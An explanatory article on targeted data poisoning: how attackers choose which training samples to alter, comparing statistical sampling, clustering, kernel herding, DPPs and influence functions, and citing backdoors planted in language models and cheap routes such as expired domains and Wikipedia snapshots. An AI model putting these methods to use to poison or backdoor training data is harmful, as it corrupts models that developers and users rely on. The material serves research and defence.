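# Targeted data poisoning of neural network training sets: how samples are chosen and how the damage compares with random manipulation

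## What it means to poison a training set, and what "targeted" refers to

Data poisoning means deliberately altering, adding or removing training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. Someone else trains the model in the ordinary way on the tampered data, and the attacker never touches the finished model. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first known attack, in 2006, misled a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

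Most attackers can reach only a small part of a training set. The poison budget is the number or share of training samples they may alter, and the poison set is the samples they do alter or add. Because the budget is limited, attackers have to decide which samples to use. They can pick them uniformly at random (random selection) or by some rule (chosen selection), and experiments can measure how much a rule improves on random selection.

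### How altered samples change a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, say an email, to one of several classes, say "spam" and "legitimate". Its behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written $\theta$. Training sets these numbers with the help of labelled samples, pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and its correct class. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the prediction for one sample misses its label, and training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all $N$ samples:

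$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),\, y_i\big)$$

A neural network is trained in many small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of samples, works out for each one which change to the parameters would lower its loss fastest, averages these changes and moves the parameters a little in that direction. A sample with a wrong label contributes to the average like any other, but it moves the parameters towards reproducing the error. Each step starts from the parameters the last one produced, so a bad sample early in training affects every later step.

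A toy example shows why the choice of samples matters. Suppose a spam filter uses only the number of links in a message and labels it spam if that number exceeds a learned cut-off. Its training set has ten messages, one for each link count from one to ten. Those with five links or fewer are legitimate, and the rest are spam. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A cut-off at five links then gives an average loss of zero.

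Suppose an attacker reverses two labels. Reversing those of the messages with nine and ten links doesn't move the cut-off, because its loss rises to 0.2 but every other cut-off does worse. Reversing the labels for six and seven links moves the cut-off to seven, so spam with six or seven links gets through. Reversing those for seven and eight does more damage. It moves the best cut-off to eight, with a loss of 0.1, so the filter lets through spam with six, seven or eight links, even though the attacker didn't change the label of the six-link message.

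Altering samples far from the boundary can do more damage than altering those near it. In the toy case, every wrong answer counts equally, wherever it lies. But many classifiers train on a loss that grows with the size of the mistake, which gives distant samples more weight. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) used a loss of this kind and expected an aggressive attacker to reverse labels far from the boundary.

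### The attack as a two-level problem

The attacker's problem contains the victim's problem inside it. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, give each training sample a marker $s_i$, which is 1 if the attacker alters the sample and 0 if not. With $k$ for the poison budget and a tilde for data after the attack, the problem reads:

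$$\max_{s,\,\tilde{x},\,\tilde{y}} \; J(\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_i,\theta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \le k$$

Wherever $s_i = 0$, the sample keeps its original input and label. The steps in the formula happen from right to left. The attacker chooses at most $k$ samples and a change to each, the victim trains on the result to get parameters $\theta^*$, and $J$ measures how well those parameters serve the attacker. Sosnin and colleagues write the inner step as the victim's actual training run, with a fixed starting point and sample order, which is more exact than assuming that training reaches a perfect minimum. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes the same structure as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which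 a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as it can.

In the formula, $s$ records which samples the attacker picks, while $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ record how those samples are changed. Attacks often mix these two choices, but an attacker can put thought into one and not the other. If the only possible change is to reverse a label in a two-class problem, the attacker only has to choose $s$, so label attacks are the cleanest setting for studying selection.

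Solving the problem exactly is impractical at any realistic size. Paudice and colleagues worked with training sets of 100 samples, and there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to pick twenty of them. Their greedy method tries flipping each remaining sample in turn, retrains each time, keeps the single most harmful flip and repeats. This takes 1,810 training runs but isn't guaranteed to find the best set. It can fail even on the ten-message filter. A greedy attacker relabelling spam messages starts with the six-link message, because no other single reversal is sure to move the cut-off. The attacker then reverses the seven-link message and so misses the more harmful pair. Sosnin and colleagues compute exact optima, but for small linear models. For deep networks, researchers use rules of thumb to choose either samples that represent the dataset or samples with a large effect on the model.

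### What the attacker can do and know

Attackers who control only the labels can carry out a label flip, in which they change a training sample's label to a wrong one and leave the input as it is. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the inputs but not the labels, and alters the inputs so slightly that the labels still look right. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to the platforms that collect them, but antivirus software or some other outside process assigns the label.

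An attacker may also add whole new samples. Lu and colleagues consider this more realistic than changing existing samples, which they say requires breaking into the victim's database. That may be too strict, since *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) lists tampering during collection, in storage and at the moment of use as separate possibilities. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) also counts deletion as poisoning, although NIST's definition mentions only inserting and modifying. An attacker who makes new samples from real ones must still choose which to copy. Altering ten samples in a set of 100 poisons 10% of the training data, while adding ten to 100 clean samples poisons about 9%. Lu and colleagues would state the latter as a 10% budget because they measure budgets relative to the clean set.

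Attackers differ in knowledge as well as access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most query the model. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note that some attacks succeed only if the attacker also knows in advance the exact test inputs that the model is to get wrong. Earlier work had left this requirement implicit.

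Rules for selecting samples differ in what an attacker needs to use them. A rule that compares raw inputs requires only the data. Many rules instead compare samples in feature space, the space of the number vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs, where similar inputs lie close together. Two photographs of one stop sign can differ in almost every pixel and still be close together in feature space. To use such a rule, an attacker needs the feature extractor, which is the part of the network that produces the vectors, or a substitute for it. Different extractors can place the same sample differently, and Cinà and colleagues report that this makes feature-space attacks less effective when the attacker does not know the victim's extractor. A rule that ranks samples by their effect on the model requires a trained model, either the victim's or a stand-in.

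Published attacks usually assume that the attacker knows a lot. Paudice and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of the learning algorithm and the training data, which they call unrealistic, because they wanted to study the worst case. Attacks that use only the training data, such as simple label flips, require less knowledge, but Lu and colleagues found that they are weak against deep networks and often fail.

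### Three goals

The function $J$ can stand for almost anything measurable on a trained model, but nearly all published attacks pursue one of three goals.

If an attacker wants the model to perform worse in general, $J$ is the average loss or the number of errors on ordinary data. NIST classifies these as "availability" attacks, because a model that is wrong often enough is no longer usable, and notes that a victim who monitors accuracy can usually detect them.

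The attacker may instead want errors only on a particular input or group of inputs, with everything else left intact. Cinà and colleagues express this goal as minimizing the sum of two losses, one on ordinary samples with their true labels and one on the target samples with the result the attacker wants. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks on a single input from attacks on an entire class.

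The remaining goal is a backdoor, a learned response that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. The attacker needs access to both the training data and the test-time input, which must contain the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

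### Two meanings of "targeted"

The word "targeted" is confusing in this literature because it can refer to either the training samples an attacker chooses or the test samples the attack is meant to affect. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017), a game-theoretic study, uses "targeted corruption" for a setting in which the adversary selects which training samples to replace. In most work on neural networks, the word describes the result instead. NIST and Cinà and colleagues both call an attack targeted when it causes errors on particular test samples, and neither definition mentions how the attacker picked the training samples. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) separates the two in its notation, with one symbol for the set of altered training samples and another for the test example whose prediction the attacker wants to change.

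It helps to have separate names for the two meanings of "targeted". "Chosen selection" means that the attacker aims at particular training samples. An "outcome-targeted attack" is meant to cause errors on a particular input, class or group, however the attacker picked the samples. Backdoors are also outcome-targeted, because the inputs that carry the trigger form a group. The two properties are independent, and published work covers all four combinations.

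| | Broad outcome: a worse model overall | Chosen outcome: errors on one input, class or group |
|---|---|---|
| **Random selection** | The attacker draws training samples by lot and gives each a wrong label, the basic label flip in Zhao and colleagues | The attacker scatters 250 poisoned documents at random through the training data to plant a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues did |
| **Chosen selection** | The attacker searches for the flips that raise the overall error most, as in Paudice and colleagues | The attacker finds a cluster of similar samples and flips labels there, so that the model fails on that group, an attack that Cinà and colleagues describe |

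Souly and colleagues added their documents to the training data, so "random" describes where the documents ended up, not a random choice of existing samples to alter. In the cluster attack, the choice of victim group determines which samples are chosen, and it would be hard to separate the damage caused by clever selection from the damage caused by the samples being in the right region.

An attacker who wants errors on one class will often alter samples from only one class, and may pick them at random within it. This selection is random within the class but not across the whole training set, so a comparison has to state which pool it means for its random baseline to be meaningful. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) similarly recommended that evaluators state which samples an attacker can modify in each class, and how many.

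### Where untrusted training data comes from

The public web is the largest source. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), written jointly with the US National Security Agency and other American, British and New Zealand agencies, describes two weak points. First, some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later downloads from that domain contain. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains for effective poisoning would cost roughly 1,000 US dollars in many cases, and 60 dollars for one dataset. Second, Wikipedia publishes copies of its text at known times, so a false edit made shortly before can enter the copy before anyone corrects it. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. These figures come from 2023 research and describe what was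 possible, not attacks that took place.

An attacker could also infiltrate the outside contractors from whom developers often buy data for the later stages of training a language model, although Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of this is less well studied. Other routes listed in *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) are crowdsourced labelling, insiders, shared model repositories and training schemes in which several parties contribute data.

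Some people now poison data openly, as a protest. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a project that asks website owners to serve faulty code to the programs that collect training data. Landymore thought it unclear whether many would take part or whether AI companies could filter the material out. By August, a Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The article's main example of success is a search engine's AI summary that repeated a false report of the US president's death. This is weak evidence of poisoning in the strict sense, because the summary may have drawn on pages fetched at that moment rather than on training data.

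Some of these routes give the attacker much more choice than others. The buyer of an expired domain gets only the samples hosted there. A contractor sees only the samples the employer hands out, and a protester who posts false text online may know nothing about the rest of the dataset. The formula above lets the attacker pick any $k$ of the $N$ samples, which fits an insider or intruder with access to the whole dataset much better than it fits these three attackers.

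## How statistical sampling finds representative samples

An attacker who can alter any $k$ of the $N$ samples in a training set, and wants them to represent the rest, has the same problem as a statistician planning a survey. According to *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed in 1894 that a sample should be a miniature of the population. Brewer recounts in a history of survey sampling that the International Statistical Institute accepted two ways of producing such a sample in 1925. One was to draw units at random. The other was purposive selection, which means picking groups of units whose averages match the population's on a few known quantities.

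According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the statisticians Gini and Galvani later applied purposive selection to records of the 1921 Italian census and questioned the accuracy of random sampling. Neyman replied in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) by comparing the two approaches. He pointed to the failure of a large purposive survey and, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, showed that random sampling within groups was preferable to the purposive samples of the day. Over the next two decades, randomization became almost mandatory.

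Many machine-learning methods again use something like purposive selection, though a computer can match a sample to a dataset on thousands of quantities instead of a few. As before, a sample that matches on every measured quantity can still differ on unmeasured ones.

### Three meanings of "representative"

The word "representative" has many uses, and *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) cites a four-part survey of them. The twelve plotted points show how the main uses differ for training data. Each letter marks one sample, and the axes show its two features. Eight samples form a large group, three form a small one, and L lies alone.

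```
7 |                 L
6 |
5 |
4 |
3 |  G  H
2 |  D  E  F              I  J  K
1 |  A  B  C
  +--------------------------------
     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
```

A sample can be representative because it lies close to the centre of a cluster, as E and J do. Chang, Ren and colleagues (2022) use this definition in *Example-based Explanations with Adversarial Attacks for Respiratory Sound Analysis*. If a network's features sorted the data perfectly, each class would form one cluster, and the sample at its centre would represent the class best. Real data are noisier, and a class can split into several clusters, so the researchers look for one representative per cluster.

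A sample can also be representative because many others lie near it. Measuring this requires a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that says how similar two samples are. For the twelve points, let $k = 2^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. This is a version of the widely used Gaussian kernel. A sample has similarity 1 with itself, 1/2 with a neighbour one step away and 1/4 with a diagonal neighbour, and the similarity between groups is practically zero. The local density at $x$ is its average similarity to the whole dataset:

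$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i)$$

E has the highest density, 0.31, followed by B and D with 0.26. J has a density of only 0.17, although it is exactly in the middle of its group. An attacker who chose the three densest samples would take them all from the large group.

Cluster centres and local density describe single samples. The remaining definition applies to a set: a subset is representative if its distribution matches that of the whole dataset. The usual measure of the mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2008), in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem*, define as the largest difference between the averages of any one function on the two sets, where the function comes from a fixed family of smooth functions. A kernel supplies a suitable family and makes the answer easy to compute. For a dataset $x_1,\dots,x_n$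 and a subset $s_1,\dots,s_m$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i,s_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(s_i,s_j)$$

The first term depends only on the dataset, so the choice of subset does not affect it. The second term lowers the score when the chosen samples resemble many others, and the third raises it when they resemble each other. A good subset therefore contains typical samples that differ from one another. Gretton and colleagues prove that for some kernels, including the Gaussian, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. With a less sensitive kernel, the MMD can be zero even when the distributions differ.

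A related property, coverage, is how well a set reaches all regions of the data. One way to measure it is the share of samples within a fixed distance of at least one chosen sample. With a distance of 1.5, the set E, J and L covers all twelve points but doesn't match their distribution, since L is a third of the set and only a twelfth of the data.

### Drawing by lot

Simple random sampling draws $m$ samples from a list of all the samples in the dataset, giving each the same chance of inclusion. It takes almost no computation and requires no features or distances. On average, the proportions in the drawn subset equal those in the dataset, but a particular draw can be far off.

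Suppose 5% of the photographs in a street photography dataset show night scenes, and someone draws 20 at random. Each draw misses the night scenes with probability 0.95, so all 20 miss them with probability $0.95^{20}$, about 36%. If the dataset holds 1,000 photographs and the draws are made without replacement, the probability is still 35.5%. Getting that probability below 5% takes 59 independent draws.

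Stratified sampling removes this risk. The sampler divides the dataset into non-overlapping groups called strata and draws at random from each. If the night scenes form a stratum with at least one reserved place, the sample will always include at least one of them. Proportional allocation would give them exactly one of the 20 places. A group making up 2% of the data would be due only 0.4 of a place, so the sampler would have to round up to include it. To estimate an average as precisely as possible, the number of places $n_h$ for a stratum should be proportional to $N_h\sigma_h$, its size times the standard deviation within it, so that more varied groups get more places for their size.

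Stratification fails when the important groups are unknown. If the dataset doesn't record the time of day, an attacker can stratify by class label, but a sample from the class "car" can still miss the cars photographed at night.

In survey statistics, cluster sampling means drawing whole existing groups and taking everything in them. If the clusters are web domains, the sampler needs only a list of domains, not of every file. The drawback is that files from one domain tend to resemble each other. For clusters of equal size $b$ whose members have correlation $\rho_c$, the variance of an estimated average is about $1 + (b-1)\rho_c$ times that of a simple random sample of the same size. With 20 files per domain and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so 100 files from five domains give about as precise an estimate as 21 files drawn independently. An attacker who buys one expired domain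 gets a single cluster, which probably represents the dataset poorly.

A sampler can also give each sample its own inclusion probability $\pi_i$, for example in proportion to the length of a document. To estimate a population total, statisticians then divide each drawn value by its $\pi_i$, which corrects for the over-representation of long documents. An attacker usually can't make that correction, because the victim's training program counts every altered sample equally, so the poison set still over-represents the samples that the attacker made more likely to be drawn.

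Randomly drawn units can cluster together even when their inclusion probabilities are right. Some designs spread the sample over a region while keeping those probabilities fixed. However, *Fast Selection of Spatially Balanced Samples* (Piersimoni and Benedetti, 2017) notes that methods based on the distances between all pairs of units need at least on the order of $N^2$ operations for $N$ units, or about a trillion for a million training samples.

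### Selecting by distance

The name k-means refers to an algorithm that looks for clusters instead of relying on known groups. The sampler supplies a feature vector for every sample and the number of clusters $k$ (here not the poison budget). The steps are:

1. Place $k$ starting centres, for instance on randomly drawn samples.
2. Assign every sample to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the samples assigned to it.
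4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.
5. Return the real sample nearest each centre.

Each round requires $Nk$ distances, which takes little computation even for large datasets. Different starting centres can lead to different clusters. An average can also fall where there are no samples. For example, the average of a ring of points lies in the hole in the middle, and the sample nearest to it is no more typical than any other on the ring.

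Zou and Marzouk (2026), in *Data Curation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials by Determinantal Point Processes*, add that k-means is sensitive to the geometry of the feature space and performs poorly when the vectors contain many numbers. They tested it on a physics task in which a model learns to predict the energy of arrangements of hafnium and oxygen atoms, with each arrangement represented by a vector of 1,160 numbers. Training sets of 1,160 arrangements chosen using k-means covered hardly more of the range of energies and forces than simple random samples did. However, they used only five clusters and drew at random within each instead of taking the sample nearest the centre, so k-means with more clusters might do better.

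The k-medoids method avoids centres in empty space by requiring every centre to be a real sample, the medoid. It looks for the set $S$ of $m$ samples with the smallest total distance from each sample to its nearest medoid:

$$\min_{|S|=m} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j\in S} d(x_i,x_j)$$

A common procedure starts with a set of medoids, tries swapping each medoid for every other sample, and keeps the swaps that lower the total distance. It accepts any measure of distance, including ones for which an average makes no sense, such as the number of edits that turn one text into another. The standard version needs all pairwise distances, and it can stop at a set that no single swap improves, even though a better set exists. It may also choose an outlier as a medoid, because one very distant sample adds a lot to the total.

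Facility location is nearly the same problem stated in terms of similarity. The name comes from planners who decide where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. With $s(i,j)$ for the similarity of two samples, the aim is to maximize

$$F(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j\in S} s(i,j)$$

If similarity is a constant minus distance, the best set for $F$ is also the best set of medoids. People usually build the set greedily, adding the sample that raises $F$ most at each step. The gain from adding a given sample never increases as the set grows, because samples near it may already have a good representative. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score if no similarity is negative. But a set with a high score can still have the wrong proportions, because $F$ depends on how close each sample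 is to its nearest representative, not on how many samples share that representative.

### Matching the distribution

Kernel herding builds a set whose distribution follows that of the data. Chen, Welling and Smola (2012), in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*, start with the sample of highest density. After $T$ picks, the next one is

$$x_{T+1} = \arg\max_{x} \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x,x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=1}^{T} k(x,x_t) \right]$$

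The first sum favours dense regions, and the second penalises regions that already have picks. *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) describes an efficient way to compute both. The sampler computes the density of every candidate once, which takes about $N^2$ similarities, and keeps a running total of each candidate's similarity to the picks. Each further pick then needs only one pass over the data.

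Chen and colleagues compared 20 herded points with 20 random ones from a distribution with 20 overlapping peaks. The random points clustered on some peaks and missed others, while the herded points were spread apart. Chen and colleagues also proved that with $T$ samples, the error of herding falls in proportion to $1/T$, and that of independent random draws in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so 30 herded samples can be about as accurate as 900 random ones.

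This comparison favors herding, because the theorem covers only the error in estimating averages of functions that the kernel can express, and the damage that a poison set does to a neural network may not be such a function. The constant in the proof also grows when the dataset's average in the kernel's feature space lies close to the edge of the region that the samples span. Chen and colleagues suggested using herding to decide which data to label, but *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) notes that few people have done so. *Generalized Kernel Thinning* describes another method of compressing datasets, which has better MMD guarantees than random draws and reduced errors even in 100 dimensions.

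Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, wanted to summarize datasets for human readers. Their method, MMD-critic, selects a set of "prototypes" by greedily maximizing

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S} k(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S} k(x_i,x_j)$$

This is the negative of the part of the squared MMD that depends on the subset. If all samples have the same self-similarity, a greedy step on $J$ ranks the candidates exactly as herding does. The only difference is that herding can pick the same sample twice.

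After choosing prototypes, MMD-critic selects "criticisms", samples that the prototypes represent poorly. It compares the density of the data with the density of the prototypes at each point and picks the points where the two differ most, while favoring variety. It often selects outliers. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) explains that prototypes can miss outliers because a subset much smaller than the dataset can match its overall distribution without containing anything similar to some of them.

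On images of handwritten digits, Kim and colleagues classified each test image by the label of its nearest prototype. MMD-critic did as well as k-medoids or better, and its advantage was clearest for the first few prototypes. They also ran a study in which at most four participants assigned new animal photographs to one of six groups. Participants were right 75% of the time when they saw prototypes of each group, 55% when they saw the same number of random examples, and 87.5% when they saw prototypes and criticisms together. With so few participants, these figures are weak evidence, and people learning from pictures may need different examples than a neural network does.

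The mathematical guarantee for MMD-critic is also weaker than it looks. Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on the paper list conditions under which the greedy set reaches 63% of the best possible $J$. One of them limits the similarity between any two different samples to about $1/n^3$ of a sample's similarity with itself. For 1,000 samples that is one billionth, so a kernel that meets this condition gives any two different samples almost no similarity. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still work well when they aren't met, but the guarantee no longer applies.

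Some later methods weight prototypes unequally. According to *SPOT* (2021), MMD-critic gives each of $m$ prototypes the weight $1/m$, while ProtoDash learns a weight for each. Learned weights are more useful for summarizing a dataset than for attacking one, because an attacker would have to insert copies of a sample to make it count more.

### Determinantal point processes

Herding returns the same set every time. A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a random draw that makes varied sets more likely. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Determinantal point processes for machine learning*, describe DPPs as models of repulsion that arise in quantum physics. The sampler computes the kernel matrix $K$, which holds the similarity of every pair of samples. For draws of a fixed size $m$, the probability of a set $S$ is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to it:

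$$P(S) \propto \det\left([K_{ij}]_{i,j\in S}\right)$$

If each sample has similarity 1 with itself, the determinant for two samples is $1-k(x,y)^2$. It is 1 for a pair with similarity 0, 3/4 for a pair with similarity 1/2, and zero for identical samples, so a DPP never draws identical samples together. Exact sampling procedures avoid listing every possible set by starting from a decomposition of the kernel matrix. In general, this decomposition takes on the order of $N^3$ operations for $N$ samples, which is too many for a large training set without some approximation.

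In the tests by Zou and Marzouk, training sets drawn from a DPP covered a wider range of energies and forces than random or k-means samples. The models trained on them were more accurate at most training set sizes and varied less from one draw to the next. MaxVol, another method in the comparison, searches for the samples whose feature vectors span the largest volume, which tends to select points at the outer edge of the data. It gave the best fit. The most useful training samples are therefore not always the typical ones, at least for the simple linear model in this experiment.

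### Three picks from twelve points

On the plotted points, k-medoids and herding choose two of the same points but differ on the third. The best medoids are E, J and L. L is included because it would otherwise be more than five units from its nearest medoid, and placing a second medoid in the large group instead wouldn't reduce the other distances enough to make up for that.

Herding first picks E, which has the highest density. Every sample in the large group is then penalized for its similarity to E, so herding picks J next, with a score of 0.17. The penalty is smaller for the last pick, and herding picks A, which scores 0.12 against 0.08 for L. Two of the three picks come from the group that holds two thirds of the data, and none is an outlier.

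| Rule | Picks | Total distance to nearest pick | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest local density | E, B, D | 32.4 | 0.257 |
| k-medoids | E, J, L | 10.2 | 0.156 |
| Kernel herding | E, J, A | 14.7 | 0.132 |

Each method does best by its own criterion. Three points drawn at random have a squared MMD of 0.219 on average, so the three densest points match the dataset worse than a typical random draw, even though each is a good representative on its own. Herding also misses a better set, D, F and J, which has a squared MMD of 0.116, because it picks E first and keeps it. Chen and colleagues warn that greedy picks need not form the best set.

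A DPP, by contrast, would be about as likely to choose A, J and L as E, J and L, because its determinant is practically 1 for both sets, even though E is the centre of its group and A is a corner. With this kernel, a DPP favours samples that are unlike each other, whether or not they are typical.

### Why the feature space decides the answer

Every method that uses distances depends on the features used to measure them. Suppose the horizontal axis of the plot uses a unit ten times as large, so that each horizontal coordinate shrinks to a tenth of its value. The samples haven't changed, but I, J and K now lie less than one unit from F. The best medoids become B, F and L, and the small group on the right loses its representative.

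Using a neural network's features can change which samples are close together far more than changing units can. For handwritten digits, Kim and colleagues compared raw pixels, which works because the images are small and simple. For photographs of dogs, they used vectors of 2,048 numbers from a trained image network. With these features, the prototypes were ordinary views of each breed, and the criticisms included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture. In a set of slides, Jitkrittum asks how much of this success came from the image network. Kim and colleagues didn't repeat the selection with other features, so their tests can't answer that question.

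Features can also fail to capture what the model has to learn. Zou and Marzouk attribute the weak k-means result to this problem, since spreading a sample across clusters of feature vectors did not spread it across energies. The Italian census dispute concerned the same problem, with a handful of averages instead of 1,160 numbers.

A network's features also change while it trains. *SAMOSA* (Kim, Khanna and Agiollo, 2025) tracked the atypical samples of an image dataset as one network trained. It identified them as the samples on which two training methods gave the most different predictions. One example is a kayak in the class "ship", where ferries are much more common. Early in training, the atypical samples lay where the classes still overlapped, and later they moved to the borders between the class clusters. By the end, the samples with the highest scores were mostly isolated outliers.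 The evidence is a series of two-dimensional pictures, which distort distances, but it suggests that samples selected with a half-trained network could differ from those selected with the finished one.

### What an attacker needs

An attacker can use any of these methods without the test inputs they hope to affect, and without the victim's model if another network can supply the features. The methods differ in how much of the dataset the attacker has to see.

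| Method | What the attacker needs | Rough cost for $N$ samples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | A list of the samples | One draw per pick |
| Stratified | A known group for every sample, such as its label | One pass over the data |
| Cluster sampling | A list of groups, and access to everything in the groups drawn | One draw per group |
| Unequal probabilities | A size or importance figure for every sample | One pass, or $N^2$ for designs that use all pairwise distances |
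| k-means | Feature vectors for all samples | $N$ times the number of clusters, per round |
| k-medoids, facility location | Distances or similarities between all pairs | At least $N^2$ |
| Herding, MMD-critic | Feature vectors and a kernel | $N^2$ once, then $N$ per pick |
| DPP | The full kernel matrix | Up to $N^3$ for exact draws |

An insider with a copy of the training set can use any of these sampling designs. Someone who sees the data only as they arrive has fewer options, because most designs for well-spread samples require the entire population in advance. *Sequential Spatially Balanced Sampling* (Jauslin, Panahbehagh and Tillé, 2021) presents a design that requires only a group of units at a time.

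An attacker who can reach only part of a dataset can still try to choose samples that represent all of it. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) introduced ProtoDash, which can select prototypes from one dataset to match another. The owner of an expired domain could in principle compare the files there with a public dataset similar to the victim's and pick those that match it best. But the selection can't include night scenes if the domain hosts only daytime photographs.

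## Choosing samples by their effect on a model instead

Cluster centres and herded samples are typical of a dataset, but a model may depend much more on other samples. An attacker can instead score every sample by its effect on a trained model and alter those with the highest scores. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) divides existing importance scores into those based on clusters, on a model's outputs, and on its loss or the loss's derivatives.

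### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a sample's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Measuring a million samples this way takes a million training runs. An influence function instead uses a single trained model to estimate the change. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to neural networks.

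Suppose training gives one sample $z$ slightly more weight, so that its loss counts $\frac{1}{N}+\epsilon$ in the total instead of $\frac{1}{N}$. The influence of $z$ on a test sample is the rate at which the test loss changes as $\epsilon$ grows from zero:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(z_{\text{test}},\theta^*)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the trained parameters and $\ell(z,\theta^*)$ for the loss on $z$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast a loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from $\theta^*$. Multiplying the gradient of the loss on $z$ by $-H^{-1}$ gives the parameter shift that extra weight on $z$ would cause. The shift is larger in directions where the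 training loss rises slowly. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the test sample's loss gives the change in test loss. Removing $z$ takes away a weight of $1/N$, so the predicted change is $-\mathcal{I}/N$.

A toy model has one parameter and predicts the same delivery time for every parcel. Its five training parcels took 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 days. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets the prediction to the average, four days. For a test parcel that took five days, the formula predicts that removing the three-day parcel from training lowers the loss by 0.20, and the actual decrease is 0.22. The formula is less accurate for the ten-day parcel. It predicts that removing that parcel raises the loss by 1.2, but the actual increase is 2.6. Removing the four-day parcel changes nothing, because the model already predicts it exactly.

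But an attacker can still do damage by changing the four-day parcel's record to zero days, which lowers the average to 3.2 and raises the test loss by 1.1. To estimate the effect of an alteration, Koh and Liang subtract the influence of the original sample from that of the altered one and divide by $N$. A score computed on clean data therefore estimates the effect of removing a sample, which can be very different from the effect of giving it a wrong label.

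The formula assumes that training has reached the single minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which is usually not true of neural networks. To use it, an attacker needs the trained parameters, the test sample, and the training data for computing $H$. Inverting $H$ exactly is impractical for a network with millions of parameters, so Koh and Liang approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient without constructing the full matrix.

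### One altered photograph

Koh and Liang used influence to attack a network that told dogs from fish. It was trained on 1,800 images and classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591 images, they looked for a change to a single training image, too small to see, that would make the retrained network misclassify the test image. They succeeded for 335, or 57%. Altering two training images raised this to 77%, and with ten they failed on only one test image.

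Altering ambiguous or mislabelled training images was effective. One such image showed both a dog and a fish, and the network was less confident about it than about any other training image. Koh and Liang explain that low confidence means a high loss, which gives the sample more influence.

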